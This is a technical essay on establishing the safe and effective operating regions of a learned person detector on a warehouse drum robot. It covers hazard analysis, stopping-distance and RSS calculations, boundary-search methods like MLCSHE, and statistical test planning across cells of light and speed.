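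Hawkins and colleagues look for ways the detector could go wrong by adapting the guidewords of HAZOP, an established method in which analysts apply words such as "less" or "other than" to each part of a design. An analyst might think of the detector reporting only one worker when two are standing together ("less"), or classifying a kneeling worker as a drum ("other than"). The York guidance suggests extra guidewords for autonomous systems, including "erroneous but credible". For example, the detector might place a worker at 4 metres who is actually at 2.5 metres, and nothing about the report would look wrong.

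### Hazards from accurate outputs

Guidewords direct attention to errors, but accurate outputs can also lead to harm. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways a component's output can contribute to a hazard, based on whether the output is of a kind that developers expected from their tests and whether it is accurate.

| Mode | Published example | Drum-store example |
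|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly locates old lane markings that no longer apply, and follows them. | The detector correctly outlines a worker's body, as in its training pictures, and the robot steers into the pole the worker is carrying. |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane edge seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane. | The detector places workers slightly too far away, and the robot brakes late. |
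| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left, which its training rewards, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. | The detector correctly reports a visitor behind a window, and the robot halts in front of the emergency exit. |
| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background. | The detector misses a worker in a white suit kneeling against a white wall. |

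"Accurate" here means close to the reference used in development, such as the labels on the training pictures. A test that only counts errors will therefore miss half these modes. According to Smith and colleagues, developers can largely prevent the expected modes with better training data and tests, while the unexpected ones need more detection and recovery during operation.

The same paper distinguishes the error at which an output stops being accurate from the error at which it becomes unsafe. The second, the safety threshold, comes from the safety limits of the whole system, and the analyst has to work out the component's share of them. The paper does not specify how to do this. For the drum robot, the analyst can use the stopping distance.

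### The stopping distance and the other limits

Suppose that the brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the detector reports a worker and then slow the robot by 1 m/s every second. The analyst wants at least 0.5 metres to remain between the robot and the worker. At speed v, the robot travels 0.5v metres before braking and v²/2 metres during it, so the distance it needs is

d(v) = 0.5v + v²/2 + 0.5 metres.

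At the top speed of 1.5 m/s, d(v) is 0.75 + 1.125 + 0.5 = 2.375 metres. If racks and corners limit the clear view to 3 metres, the highest safe speed solves d(v) = 3, or v² + v − 5 = 0, and is about 1.79 m/s.

Harder braking would raise this limit, but the cradle holds a drum securely only up to an acceleration of 1.2 m/s². The cradle also limits speed in bends, where the sideways acceleration is v²/r. In the tightest bend, with a radius r of 3 metres, the robot must stay below √(1.2 × 3) ≈ 1.90 m/s. The two limits together allow speeds up to 1.79 m/s. The blocked exit cannot be expressed as a limit on speed or light, so the site operator handles it separately by keeping a second way out of every aisle.

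Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to validate and document the assumptions behind such distances. One assumption here is that the floor is dry. If water halves the robot's deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the speed limit falls to 1.35 m/s, which is below the robot's top speed. The rule that parks the robot after each wash therefore keeps S valid as well as protecting the detector's performance.

The calculation also tells the supplier what the detector has to achieve in each strip of the operational envelope:

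| Light level | Top speed | Distance needed | Left over from 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–500 lux | 1.5 m/s | 2.375 m | 0.625 m |
| 100–200 lux | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 40–100 lux | 0.5 m/s | 0.875 m | 2.125 m |

At 1.5 m/s, the robot covers the spare 0.625 metres in 0.42 seconds, so a camera taking ten pictures a second gives the detector about four chances to report a worker who comes into view at 3 metres. At 1.79 m/s there is no spare distance, and the detector would have to report the worker from the first picture.

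The safety threshold for errors in distance also depends on speed. Suppose that the robot brakes for anyone reported within 3 metres, and that the supplier calls a distance accurate if it is within 0.3 metres of the truth. At 1.5 m/s, the robot has 0.625 metres to spare, so an overestimate of 0.4 metres is safe even though it is inaccurate. At 1.7 m/s, it has only about 0.2 metres to spare, so an overestimate of 0.25 metres is unsafe, although the supplier would call it accurate.

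### Safe whatever the detector does, or safe if it works

The analyst assumes that the bumper makes contact harmless at speeds up to 0.25 m/s. The two possible meanings of "safe" then give the drum robot two safe regions:

- the unconditional safe region, v ≤ 0.25 m/s, whatever the detector reports;
- the conditional safe region, v ≤ 1.79 m/s, *provided* the detector reports every worker in the robot's path at a distance of at least d(v).

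Neither speed limit mentions the light level. Light affects safety only through the detector, and the detector appears only in the proviso.

To derive the unconditional region, the analyst must know the complete range of possible outputs. According to Adelard's study for ONR, this is realistic only if the outputs are simple or something physical limits their effect. The region also depends on conventional equipment such as the bumper, and better equipment can enlarge it. For example, a conventional laser scanner that reliably stops the robot for anything within 1 metre would raise the speed limit to 0.62 m/s.

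The scanner's short range would still keep the robot far below its top speed. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited performance of such safety monitors as a major bottleneck. Designs that pair a learned component with a verifiable monitor usually do not let the monitor use the component's outputs. Bansal and colleagues allow this and derive conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds.

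In the conditional region, only the effective region E can show that the proviso holds, so the safe region S and E are not independent checks. They must also use the same measure of performance. Suppose the proviso requires the detector to find people at a given distance. If the supplier has shown only that it finds 99.9% of people in a set of pictures, with no record of their distances, E does not satisfy the proviso.

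The argument becomes circular if the analyst and the supplier rely on each other's figures. Suppose the analyst takes 3 metres from the supplier's data sheet, and the supplier calls the detector effective at 3 metres because the hazard analysis assumes it. The documents then agree even though nobody has measured how well the detector works at that distance. To avoid this, the analyst should derive d(v) from the brakes and the sight lines and give it to the supplier as a fixed requirement to test against. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a similar order, in which engineers first set safety requirements for the behaviour of the whole system and then derive requirements for its parts.

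Control theorists make the same separation with a perception contract, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety (2026)* uses. The contract specifies, for each true state of the system, a set of outputs that the perception component may produce. Two things then need proof or evidence:

- The real component's outputs stay within the contract in the stated environments.
- The system stays safe for *any* outputs within the contract.

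A contract for the drum robot might require the detector to report every worker within 3 metres and to overestimate the distance by at most 0.2 metres. The robot then starts braking at least 2.8 metres from the worker, and the speed limit becomes 1.70 m/s. The analyst can prove this without knowing anything else about the detector, while the supplier tests whether the detector meets the contract. A stricter contract allows higher speeds but is harder to meet.

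In earlier work, Dean, Taylor and colleagues calculated how much perception error a controller could tolerate and demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway (*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, 2020). *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) instead started with the training data and estimated how quickly errors grow with distance from it. If the error is 0.05 metres at a training point and grows by at most 0.1 metres per metre, it cannot exceed 0.15 metres at a point 1 metre away. But the growth rate is itself estimated from data, so the guarantee can fail if the estimate is too low.

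### Reachability analysis

A short formula is enough for one robot and one stationary worker. For more complicated systems, reachability analysis calculates all the states the system can reach from a given set of starting states and checks whether any are unsafe. Suppose the robot starts 2.8 to 3 metres from a worker, moving at 1.4 to 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and braking of 1 to 1.2 m/s². In the worst combination, it stops 2.8 − 0.75 − 1.125 = 0.925 metres from the worker, so every other combination is safe too.

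A barrier certificate gives a similar guarantee without following the motion step by step. It is a function of the system's state that shows the system cannot cross into an unsafe region. If the robot is moving towards the worker at speed v and braking at 1 m/s², the distance x between them falls at the rate v. Since v²/2 also falls at the rate v, x − v²/2 stays constant. For any starting speed and distance, if this quantity is at least 0.5 when braking begins, it is still at least 0.5 when v reaches zero, so the robot stops at least half a metre away.

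Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the formula EB(S) ⊆ S to express the same idea for a car's emergency braking system. If emergency braking begins in a safe state, every state that follows must also be safe.

These methods are difficult to apply directly to an image detector. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed reachability methods for systems with learned components. The methods worked for certain simple neural networks that output control commands, but not for practical networks that perceive or track objects. They are also conservative, and can label so much safe behaviour unsafe that little of the safe region remains. The analyst can avoid the first problem by replacing the detector with a perception contract and analysing the rest of the system.

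### Distance rules for moving traffic

On a road, safety also depends on what other people do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars (2017)*, which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars. It cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it could avoid all such situations only by staying off the road. RSS therefore makes limited assumptions about other road users and uses those assumptions to derive safe distances.

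*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles (2020)* gives the RSS distance for a car that follows another:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at least as hard as b_min, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. For a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, with ρ = 0.5 and b_min = 1, the formula reduces to 0.5v + v²/2, which is the drum robot's distance without the margin. If the robot might still be accelerating at 0.5 m/s² when the detector reports a worker, its speed limit falls from 1.79 to 1.57 m/s.

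*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services (2026)* explains that under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if two vehicles are closer than the safe distance both lengthwise and sideways. Cars driving side by side in separate lanes can therefore be safe. When a situation becomes dangerous, the car must carry out a prescribed "proper response", such as braking.

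RSS aims to guarantee "collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem", as Hasuo (2022) puts it in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. *Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* states such theorems for cars driving in the same lane, in the same or opposite directions. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement (2024)* points out that the proofs require all traffic participants, including those the manufacturer does not control, to satisfy certain constraints.

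The drum store has the same problem, because d(v) assumes that the worker stands still. A worker who walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 × (0.5 + v) metres before the robot stops, and allowing for this would lower the speed limit to 0.74 m/s. To keep the limit at 1.79 m/s, the operator instead requires workers to stand still while the robot is moving in their aisle. The limit then depends on people following this rule, which a site operator can enforce much more easily than a car manufacturer can control other drivers.

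The RSS safe region also depends on perception. The formula compares d_min with the true gap between the cars, and a car cannot make this comparison if it fails to detect the car in front.

### Searching for the boundary in simulation

Sometimes no formula connects a detector's output to a collision, because the output passes through software that predicts movements and plans a route. Engineers can then run the whole system in a simulator. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions (2024)* notes that different prediction errors can have different consequences for the system. It also cites experiments by Haq and colleagues in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests of the learned component alone had missed.

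Sharifi and colleagues developed MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), a method that searches for combinations of a scenario and a component's behaviour near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The search generates the detector's outputs instead of taking them from a real detector, so the boundary applies to any detector in the same system, including one the supplier has retrained. For the drum robot, such a search might combine a worker at a bend with an output that places the worker a metre too far away, and record whether the robot stops in time.

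MLCSHE is a cooperative evolutionary algorithm with two populations, one of scenarios and one of output sequences. Splitting the problem this way makes each search space smaller. The algorithm pairs scenarios with output sequences and simulates the pairs. It gives each member the score of its best pair, then selects, recombines and randomly alters members to produce the next generation. It also keeps a small archive from each population, containing the best member and some randomly chosen, sufficiently different ones.

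The boundary is probabilistic because similar inputs can have different outcomes. For example, pedestrians in the simulator move at random. The user chooses a threshold p, such as 10%, and a region counts as unsafe if more than that share of its inputs lead to a violation. For each pair, the algorithm looks at the simulated pairs nearby and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share that are unsafe. With L and U as the ends of this interval, the score is

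max(|U − p|, |L − p|) / max(p, 1 − p).

A low score means the pair is close to the boundary and enough simulations are nearby to be confident of it. With p = 5%, an interval from 5% to 15% gives a score of 0.105, and one from 40% to 60% gives 0.579.

The researchers tested MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario had seven variables, including the weather, time of day and density of pedestrians. The search also generated up to two artificial obstacle detections, each with 11 variables, for 29 dimensions in total. A simulation was unsafe if Pylot came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. The researchers compared MLCSHE with a random search and a standard genetic algorithm with a single population. Each method had ten runs of about 1,300 simulations. The threshold p was 10%.

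The table shows the average number of distinct boundary pairs each method found, where "distinct" means more than 10% of the maximum possible distance apart.

| Maximum score | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.15 | 5.1 | 82.8 | 247.5 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

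MLCSHE clearly did best at scores of 0.10 and above, and was still finding new pairs when its simulations ran out. At 0.05 it did as well as the genetic algorithm, and at 0.03 only the genetic algorithm found any pairs. Sharifi and colleagues think the genetic algorithm explores one area more thoroughly, while MLCSHE covers more of the boundary.

The confidence intervals explain much of this pattern. A score of 0.01 requires an interval that stays within 0.9 percentage points of 10%, which takes roughly 4,300 simulations in one neighbourhood, over three times the total budget. A score of 0.05 takes about 170 simulations. At a score of 0.20, up to 28% of nearby inputs could be unsafe, although the boundary is supposed to be at 10%. The comparison is also limited to one driving system and one safety requirement. The researchers also tuned MLCSHE's settings on benchmark problems but took the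 genetic algorithm's settings from the literature.

Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, added models that forecast safety violations during operation and tested them in aircraft taxiing and driving. *ScenePilot (2026)* looks for traffic situations near the boundary that a car could physically handle but in which the driving system fails. These situations are particularly useful to developers because a better system could have avoided the failure. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems (2025)* cautions that search-based and learning-based methods are approximate and may miss the most critical scenarios. A search can therefore show that a point lies outside S, but finding no violations does not prove that a point lies inside.

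### Hazards that nobody listed

A common objection to deriving S in this way is that the list of hazards for a learned component is never complete. Rueß and Burton argue that many autonomous systems work in open surroundings that change over time and that nobody can fully specify. Smith and colleagues say that their classification is not meant to be complete. Sharifi and colleagues doubt that expert methods such as HAZOP can find every hazard, because the parts of the system interact in complex ways and the learned component is opaque.

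The objection is weaker for component failures than for harms and circumstances. An analyst can show that the robot is safe at 0.2 m/s without listing the detector's possible mistakes, because the argument covers all outputs. A perception contract covers all outputs within its limits, and MLCSHE tries outputs that no expert has suggested.

None of these methods finds a harm that nobody has thought of. The Pylot experiment counted only violations of the distance to the vehicle in front as unsafe, so it would not have counted hitting a pedestrian. People also choose the variables. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records (2026)* notes that users of simulation-based searches generally choose the parameters themselves, without drawing directly on crash records.

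Accident records can add hazards the analysts missed. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest an independent review of the hazard list and simulations that explore other situations and decisions. These checks are more likely to find most of the important hazards in a closed drum store than on a public road, but they cannot prove that the list is complete.

Even the unconditional region depends on the list of hazards. The analyst assumed that a touch at 0.2 m/s is harmless, which is reasonable for a worker standing on the floor, but the same touch could knock over a ladder while a worker is at the top changing a lamp. Unless the operator bans ladders from the aisles where the robot is moving, the unconditional safe region shrinks to v = 0.

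## Establishing the effective region by testing

To establish the effective region E, the supplier sets a performance requirement and divides the parameter space into small blocks called cells. It runs randomly chosen tests in each cell, calculates how high the failure rate there could be given the results, and marks the cell as effective, not effective or undecided. E consists of only the cells marked effective.

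### A requirement that tests can check

The hazard analysis relies on the detector reporting *every* worker in the robot's path at a distance of at least d(v), the distance the robot needs to stop. No number of tests can establish that it will. Adelard notes that a learned component will get some inputs wrong and so will fail any requirement written in absolute terms. The requirement should instead specify a range of inputs and an acceptable level of performance, which can vary with the conditions and the type of error. For example, a system that detects structural defects in images may have to do better on large defects than on small ones, and a false alarm may be more acceptable than a missed defect.

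For the drum robot, the analyst and the supplier agree that the detector may miss at most 1% of workers, and that the tests must show this with 95% confidence. Each test run is one encounter, in which a dummy dressed as a worker comes into view 3 metres ahead of the moving robot. The run counts as a miss if the detector has not reported the dummy by the time the gap closes to d(v).

The example uses a limit of 1% to keep the numbers small. If workers got in the robot's way 200 times a year, a detector that just met the requirement would miss them twice, so a robot with no other means of stopping would need a much stricter limit. The supplier also has to test for false alarms, but the example covers only misses.

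### How many runs a cell needs

Let p be the true miss rate in a cell. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The supplier wants a detector at the 1% limit or worse to pass with a probability of at most α = 0.05. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.01, this is −2.9957 / −0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so the supplier needs 299 clean runs. For small p, the number of runs is close to 3/p. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, and Wiesbrock's railway limit of 1 miss in 100 million would take about 300 million for each group of people.

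If the plan allows for one miss, the probability of passing is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and n has to be larger to bring it down to 5%:

| Misses allowed | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 6 | 1,182 |

The supplier has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it plans 299 runs, sees one miss and extends the test to 473. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing with no misses in the first 299 runs, and a further 2.6% chance of passing with one miss in those runs and none in the next 174. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, so the confidence is about 92%.

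The zero-miss plan has the fewest runs, but it rejects many good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 runs without a miss only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning a test that limits both kinds of mistake, rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one:

n ≥ (z₁ √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)².

Here p is the miss rate the supplier expects, p₀ is the limit, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the two risks, both equal to 1.645 when each risk is 5%. With p = 0.5% and p₀ = 1%, the formula gives about 3,130 runs per cell, of which roughly 22 may be misses. A supplier that expects its detector to miss half as often as the limit allows therefore needs about ten times as many runs as the zero-miss plan requires.

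### Twelve cells in the drum store

The site operator's first description of the envelope covers speeds up to 1.5 m/s and light from 100 to 500 lux. Working from this description, the supplier divides the light into four bands of 100 lux and the speed into three bands of 0.5 m/s, which gives 12 cells. In each cell, the supplier uses d(v) for the highest speed in the band. The 12 cells require 12 × 299 = 3,588 clean runs, which take about 120 hours at two minutes each.

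This plan does not quite match the operator's corrected envelope. It includes a cell for fast driving in the dimmest band, which the operator has since excluded. It also omits the strip from 40 to 100 lux under a failed lamp, so that strip stays outside E regardless of the test results.

Nine cells have no misses. The three cells at 100 to 200 lux each have 6 misses in 299 runs, a measured miss rate of 2%. The supplier takes the upper bound to be the miss rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing 6 or fewer misses. That rate is about 4%, so these three cells fail.

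The supplier marks a cell effective if the upper bound is at most 1%, and not effective if the measured rate is above 1%. A cell with one or two misses in 299 runs would be undecided, and would stay outside E until more runs settled it either way.

Taken alone, 6 misses could be bad luck, since a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% would produce at least that many in about 8% of such tests. But the three cells together have 18 misses in 897 runs, and a detector with a 1% miss rate would produce at least that many only about once in 200 times. The supplier can therefore be fairly sure that the detector has a real weakness in dim light.

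The detector probably overlooks certain dummies for as long as they are in view, for instance those in dark overalls in front of a dark drum. In the slowest band, the robot takes more than four seconds to use up its spare distance, so the detector gets about 42 pictures of the dummy, compared with about four in the fastest band. The number of misses is the same, so the extra pictures do not seem to help.

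The plan soon becomes impossible as parameters are added. Ten parameters in four bands each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, which need about 314 million clean runs. At two minutes a run, that is nearly 1,200 years of testing day and night. Adelard adds that in most applications a person has to review each test case, either to define the right answer beforehand or to judge the output afterwards. In the drum store, the tester knows where the dummy is, but a supplier that tests on recorded pictures needs someone to label them.

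### A road detector judged cell by cell

Real detectors can vary just as much between cells. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) trained the object detector YOLOv12 on 70,000 road pictures and examined its results on 10,000 others, sorted by weather and time of day. They counted each labelled person as one trial.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
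| All pictures | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The overall figure looks precise because it rests on nearly 25,000 people, but it gives almost no information about fog at dawn. Herd and colleagues treat that cell mainly as needing more tests, but its 22 people are enough to show that the detector does worse there than on a clear day. If the detector also found 65% of people in fog, it would find 5 or fewer out of 22 less than once in 10,000 times. People in the same picture share the same fog, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this calculation implies. Still, a few failures can be enough to rule out a cell that would need hundreds of successes to be accepted.

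At the other extreme, the test pictures included only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A plain success rate would be 0%. Herd and colleagues start with a neutral assumption for each cell and update it with the test results, which gives an estimate of 33% with very high uncertainty. This estimate mostly reflects the starting assumption, so an engineer should read it as "unknown".

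Their experiments also show that putting test results in the wrong cell can make the detector look better than it is. When they moved growing shares of the clear-day results into the cells for bad weather, even a small share made a noticeable difference in a cell with little data. If 1% of the clear-day results, about 42 people, ended up in the cell for fog at dawn or dusk, the share of people detected there would rise from 23% to about 50%. A light meter that reads too low could cause the same error in the drum store, because easy runs at 210 lux would be recorded in the band below 200.

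When a run's conditions are uncertain, Herd and colleagues split its result between cells. If the run had an 80% chance of belonging to one cell and a 20% chance of belonging to another, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in the first and 0.2 in the second. Splitting the result cannot correct the error when the meter gives a high probability to the wrong cell.

### What a clean cell promises

A clean cell shows only that, if the detector's miss rate there were 1% or more, a test like this would have come out clean at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%, since that probability would also depend on what the supplier knew beforehand. The result applies only to the version of the detector that was tested, because retraining can change its behaviour anywhere. It also applies to each cell separately, because confidence in all the cells together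 is lower.

The claim is also about the average miss rate over the whole cell, so the rate for some workers can be much higher. Suppose 5% of the workers are kneeling, and the detector misses 10% of them but nobody else. The average miss rate is 0.5%, which meets the requirement, and the cell has a 22% chance of showing no misses in testing.

The average miss rate in a cell depends on how the supplier chooses the runs. Suppose that in the cell from 200 to 300 lux, all the misses occur below 210 lux, at a rate of 4%. If the supplier spreads its runs evenly over the band, the average miss rate is 0.4%, and the test finds no misses in the cell about 30% of the time. But if the robot does most of its work in an aisle lit at 205 lux, it will miss nearly 4% of workers there.

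The supplier can avoid this by drawing the runs in each cell from the operational profile. If it already has results from a different mix, Wiesbrock suggests reweighting them to match actual use, but warns that this changes the confidence level. For example, if only 9 of the 299 runs were below 210 lux and the robot spends half its time there, those nine runs get half the weight, and even if none of them has a miss, they show only that the miss rate below 210 lux is at most 28%.

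The runs should also vary conditions that have no axis, such as the dummy's posture and outfit, its position in the aisle and the arrangement of the drums. A supplier that uses one dummy in one new jacket has tested only how well the detector finds that jacket. Adelard describes a similar problem with test data split off from the same collection as the training data. Such a test can show that the model fits the data, but it cannot reveal a fault that both parts share. In Adelard's medical example, a model trained to find anomalies in X-rays learns to recognise the name of the hospital that sent most of the positive cases, and it would score well on test X-rays from the same hospital.

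Finally, the formula assumes independent runs. Thirty seconds of video at ten pictures a second contains 300 pictures, but if they all show the same worker in the same aisle, they amount to little more than one run. The drum-robot test therefore counts encounters rather than pictures.

### Why a tested point says little about its neighbours

An engineer who has tested the robot's brakes at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s can predict the stopping distance at 1.25 m/s, because the distance changes smoothly with speed. According to Adelard, the output of a learned model is often a "poorly behaved function of the inputs", so it can be right at two nearby points and wrong between them.

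Testers of conventional software who cannot cover every input concentrate on boundary values, such as the largest number a program accepts. Adelard explains that this depends on two conditions that may not hold for a learned component. Testers must be able to identify the boundaries, and behaviour between them must be predictable from the way the program handles its data. For example, nobody can say exactly how much of a worker must be visible behind a drum before a picture counts as showing a person. Learned components have also shown defects far from any boundary that a tester would think of.

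Suppose the drum-store supplier tests only the four corners and the centre of its rectangle. At 299 runs per point, this saves 2,093 runs, and the two corners at 100 lux would probably reveal the weakness in dim light. But suppose the lamps flicker when the operator dims them to between 310 and 330 lux, and the resulting stripes in the picture make the detector miss one worker in ten. The supplier would not find out, because none of the five points is in that range.

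Random runs throughout the cell would almost certainly reveal the flicker. It affects a fifth of the band from 300 to 400 lux, so the average miss rate is at least 2%, and the chance of 299 clean runs is only about 1 in 400. Random sampling works even if the detector does not behave smoothly, but each result applies only to the cell in which the supplier took the sample. In the drum store, for example, the clean cells at 200 to 300 lux are directly beside the ones that failed.

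### Reliability from robustness and use

One way to get more out of each labelled picture is to test many small variations of it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine such tests with an operational profile to estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next input wrong. Their method divides the inputs themselves, such as the pixel values of a picture, and not physical conditions such as speed and light. It has four steps:

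1. Divide the input space into blocks so small that all inputs in a block should have the same correct label. The distance between the closest known examples with different labels sets the maximum size.
2. Estimate from recorded data how often inputs from each block occur in use.
3. Feed the classifier random inputs from each block and measure how often it is wrong.
4. Multiply each block's failure rate by its frequency and add up the results.

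The third step needs little human labelling, because every variation inherits the label of the known example in its block. If a block contains known examples with different labels, the method counts that block as failing completely. If a block contains no known examples, the method takes the classifier's most common answer there as the correct one.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to points in a square and to two standard image sets. The table compares the ordinary test error with the failure rate averaged over the blocks, first weighted equally and then weighted by use.

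| Data | Error on test set | Average over blocks | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For both sets of images, the classifier failed more often on the variations than on the test set. This supports Adelard's warning about neighbouring inputs, but the method made its variations from compressed and reconstructed images, which may be harder to classify than real ones.

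Testing time rises quickly with the number of dimensions. The square had 250 × 250 = 62,500 blocks, and at 0.04 seconds each they took about 42 minutes. A cube divided just as finely would have 15.6 million blocks and take about a week. For the images, the researchers compressed each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most frequently used blocks. That still took about 20 hours for the digits and 43 hours for the photographs.

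Testing only the most used blocks is a poor fit for the containment rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest covering, say, 99% of use and counting the rest as certain failures. The estimated failure rate then cannot fall below 1%, so the drum-robot detector could not pass even if it were perfect in every tested block. If the supplier instead assumes that the rest performs like the tested part, it ignores the rare conditions, such as a failed lamp, that are already hard to see in an average.

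Judging the classifier against its own answers is also risky. The researchers assume that it does better than random guessing in every block, and they acknowledge that where it is badly wrong, the method needs another way to find the correct label. Without one, a detector that consistently mistakes kneeling workers for drums would get a perfect score in a block with no labelled examples.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They test a random sample of blocks instead of the most used ones, and they measure rare failures with fewer tries. If a classifier fails on one variation in a million, simple random sampling needs about a million tries to find a single failure. Their sampling method finds the tenth of the variations that come closest to failing, samples around those,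 keeps the closest tenth again, and repeats. Six such rounds reach a probability of one in a million, which takes about 6,000 tries at 1,000 samples per round.

The researchers tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a route, inspects objects and docks by itself. Its camera detector had to recognise six objects in a water tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. They trained the detector on pictures from a larger simulated pool so that it could not memorise the tank. They used a hazard analysis to trace how a wrong label could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment it was inspecting. The reliability estimate stabilised as they sampled more blocks, and it improved when they trained the detector on deliberately disturbed pictures.

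On a real ground vehicle that recognised five traffic signs, the same training lowered the detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. A test of robustness alone would still have ranked this detector above one without the training. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large drop can cancel the benefit of better resistance to disturbances.

The underwater study shows that the method can run on a realistic detector, but it is still some way from establishing a region like E. All the tests ran in a simulator. The researchers also removed pictures with more than one label to keep the labels simple, whereas nearly every picture from the drum store would show a worker among drums. The variations add small disturbances to the pixels, but a change from 300 to 150 lux alters the whole picture. Zhao and colleagues list finding variations that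 match natural changes in physical conditions as an open difficulty.

### Searching for the edge of good performance

A supplier can also save runs by concentrating on where performance changes. In the drum store, the cells at 100 to 200 lux failed and the brighter ones were clean, so the edge of good performance probably lies in the failed range. The supplier first tests the upper half, from 150 to 200 lux. If that is clean, it tests 125 to 150 lux next. Otherwise, it tests 175 to 200 lux. Three rounds locate the edge to within 12.5 lux and take 897 runs for each speed band. Testing all eight 12.5-lux strips in the range would take 2,392.

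When there are many parameters, a search algorithm has to choose the next test. Most of the evidence that this helps comes from searches for the safety boundary. For example, the search by Sharifi and colleagues found far more boundary cases than random testing did with the same number of simulations. Such a search would need little change to look for a real detector's errors, but a search that works on one boundary may not work as well on another.

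Halving the band works only if there is a single edge, with good performance on one side and bad on the other. The flickering lamps would create a separate patch of failures at 310 to 330 lux, and a search starting at the dim end would never test that range. On the wet floor, the detector got worse as the light got brighter, so the search would move in the wrong direction.

The search also produces a biased sample because it picks runs that are likely to fail. Their miss rate therefore can't be used to estimate the cell's overall miss rate, and the formula for clean runs does not apply to them. The supplier should use the search to decide where to draw the cells, and then test each new cell with 299 fresh random runs.

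### Simulated tests

A simulator can run day and night, and it records where every worker is, so nobody has to label the images. Wiesbrock recommends combining statistical testing with simulation for this reason. But 299 clean runs in a simulator show only that the detector works on simulated images. The supplier needs separate evidence that the detector behaves the same way on images from a real camera.

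Adelard discusses this problem for training data. Even the most detailed simulation contains simplifications, and nobody understands well how small differences in the data affect the resulting model, so it will be difficult to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data. The same concern applies to testing, because the detector may rely on a texture or shadow that the simulator draws too cleanly, even if a person recognizes the simulated worker at once.

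The supplier can check the simulator by repeating some of its real runs in simulation. The cells at 100 to 200 lux are a better test than the clean cells, which are of little use because a simulator in which every worker is easy to see would reproduce them too. At 100 to 200 lux, the simulator should produce about 2% misses, preferably on the same dummies in the same outfits. If it produces none, the supplier should not trust it in other dim conditions.

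Even a good match between the simulator and the real store covers only the conditions the supplier compared. Agreement between 100 and 500 lux is weak evidence about 40 lux, where camera noise may behave differently. Simulation is more useful for finding failures, because the supplier can repeat each one in the real store with a single run.

### Proofs over a region of inputs

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof. A program takes a neural network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It proves that the condition holds for every input in the region, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. A proof for a whole cell would be stronger evidence than any number of clean runs, because it would leave no point in the cell unchecked.

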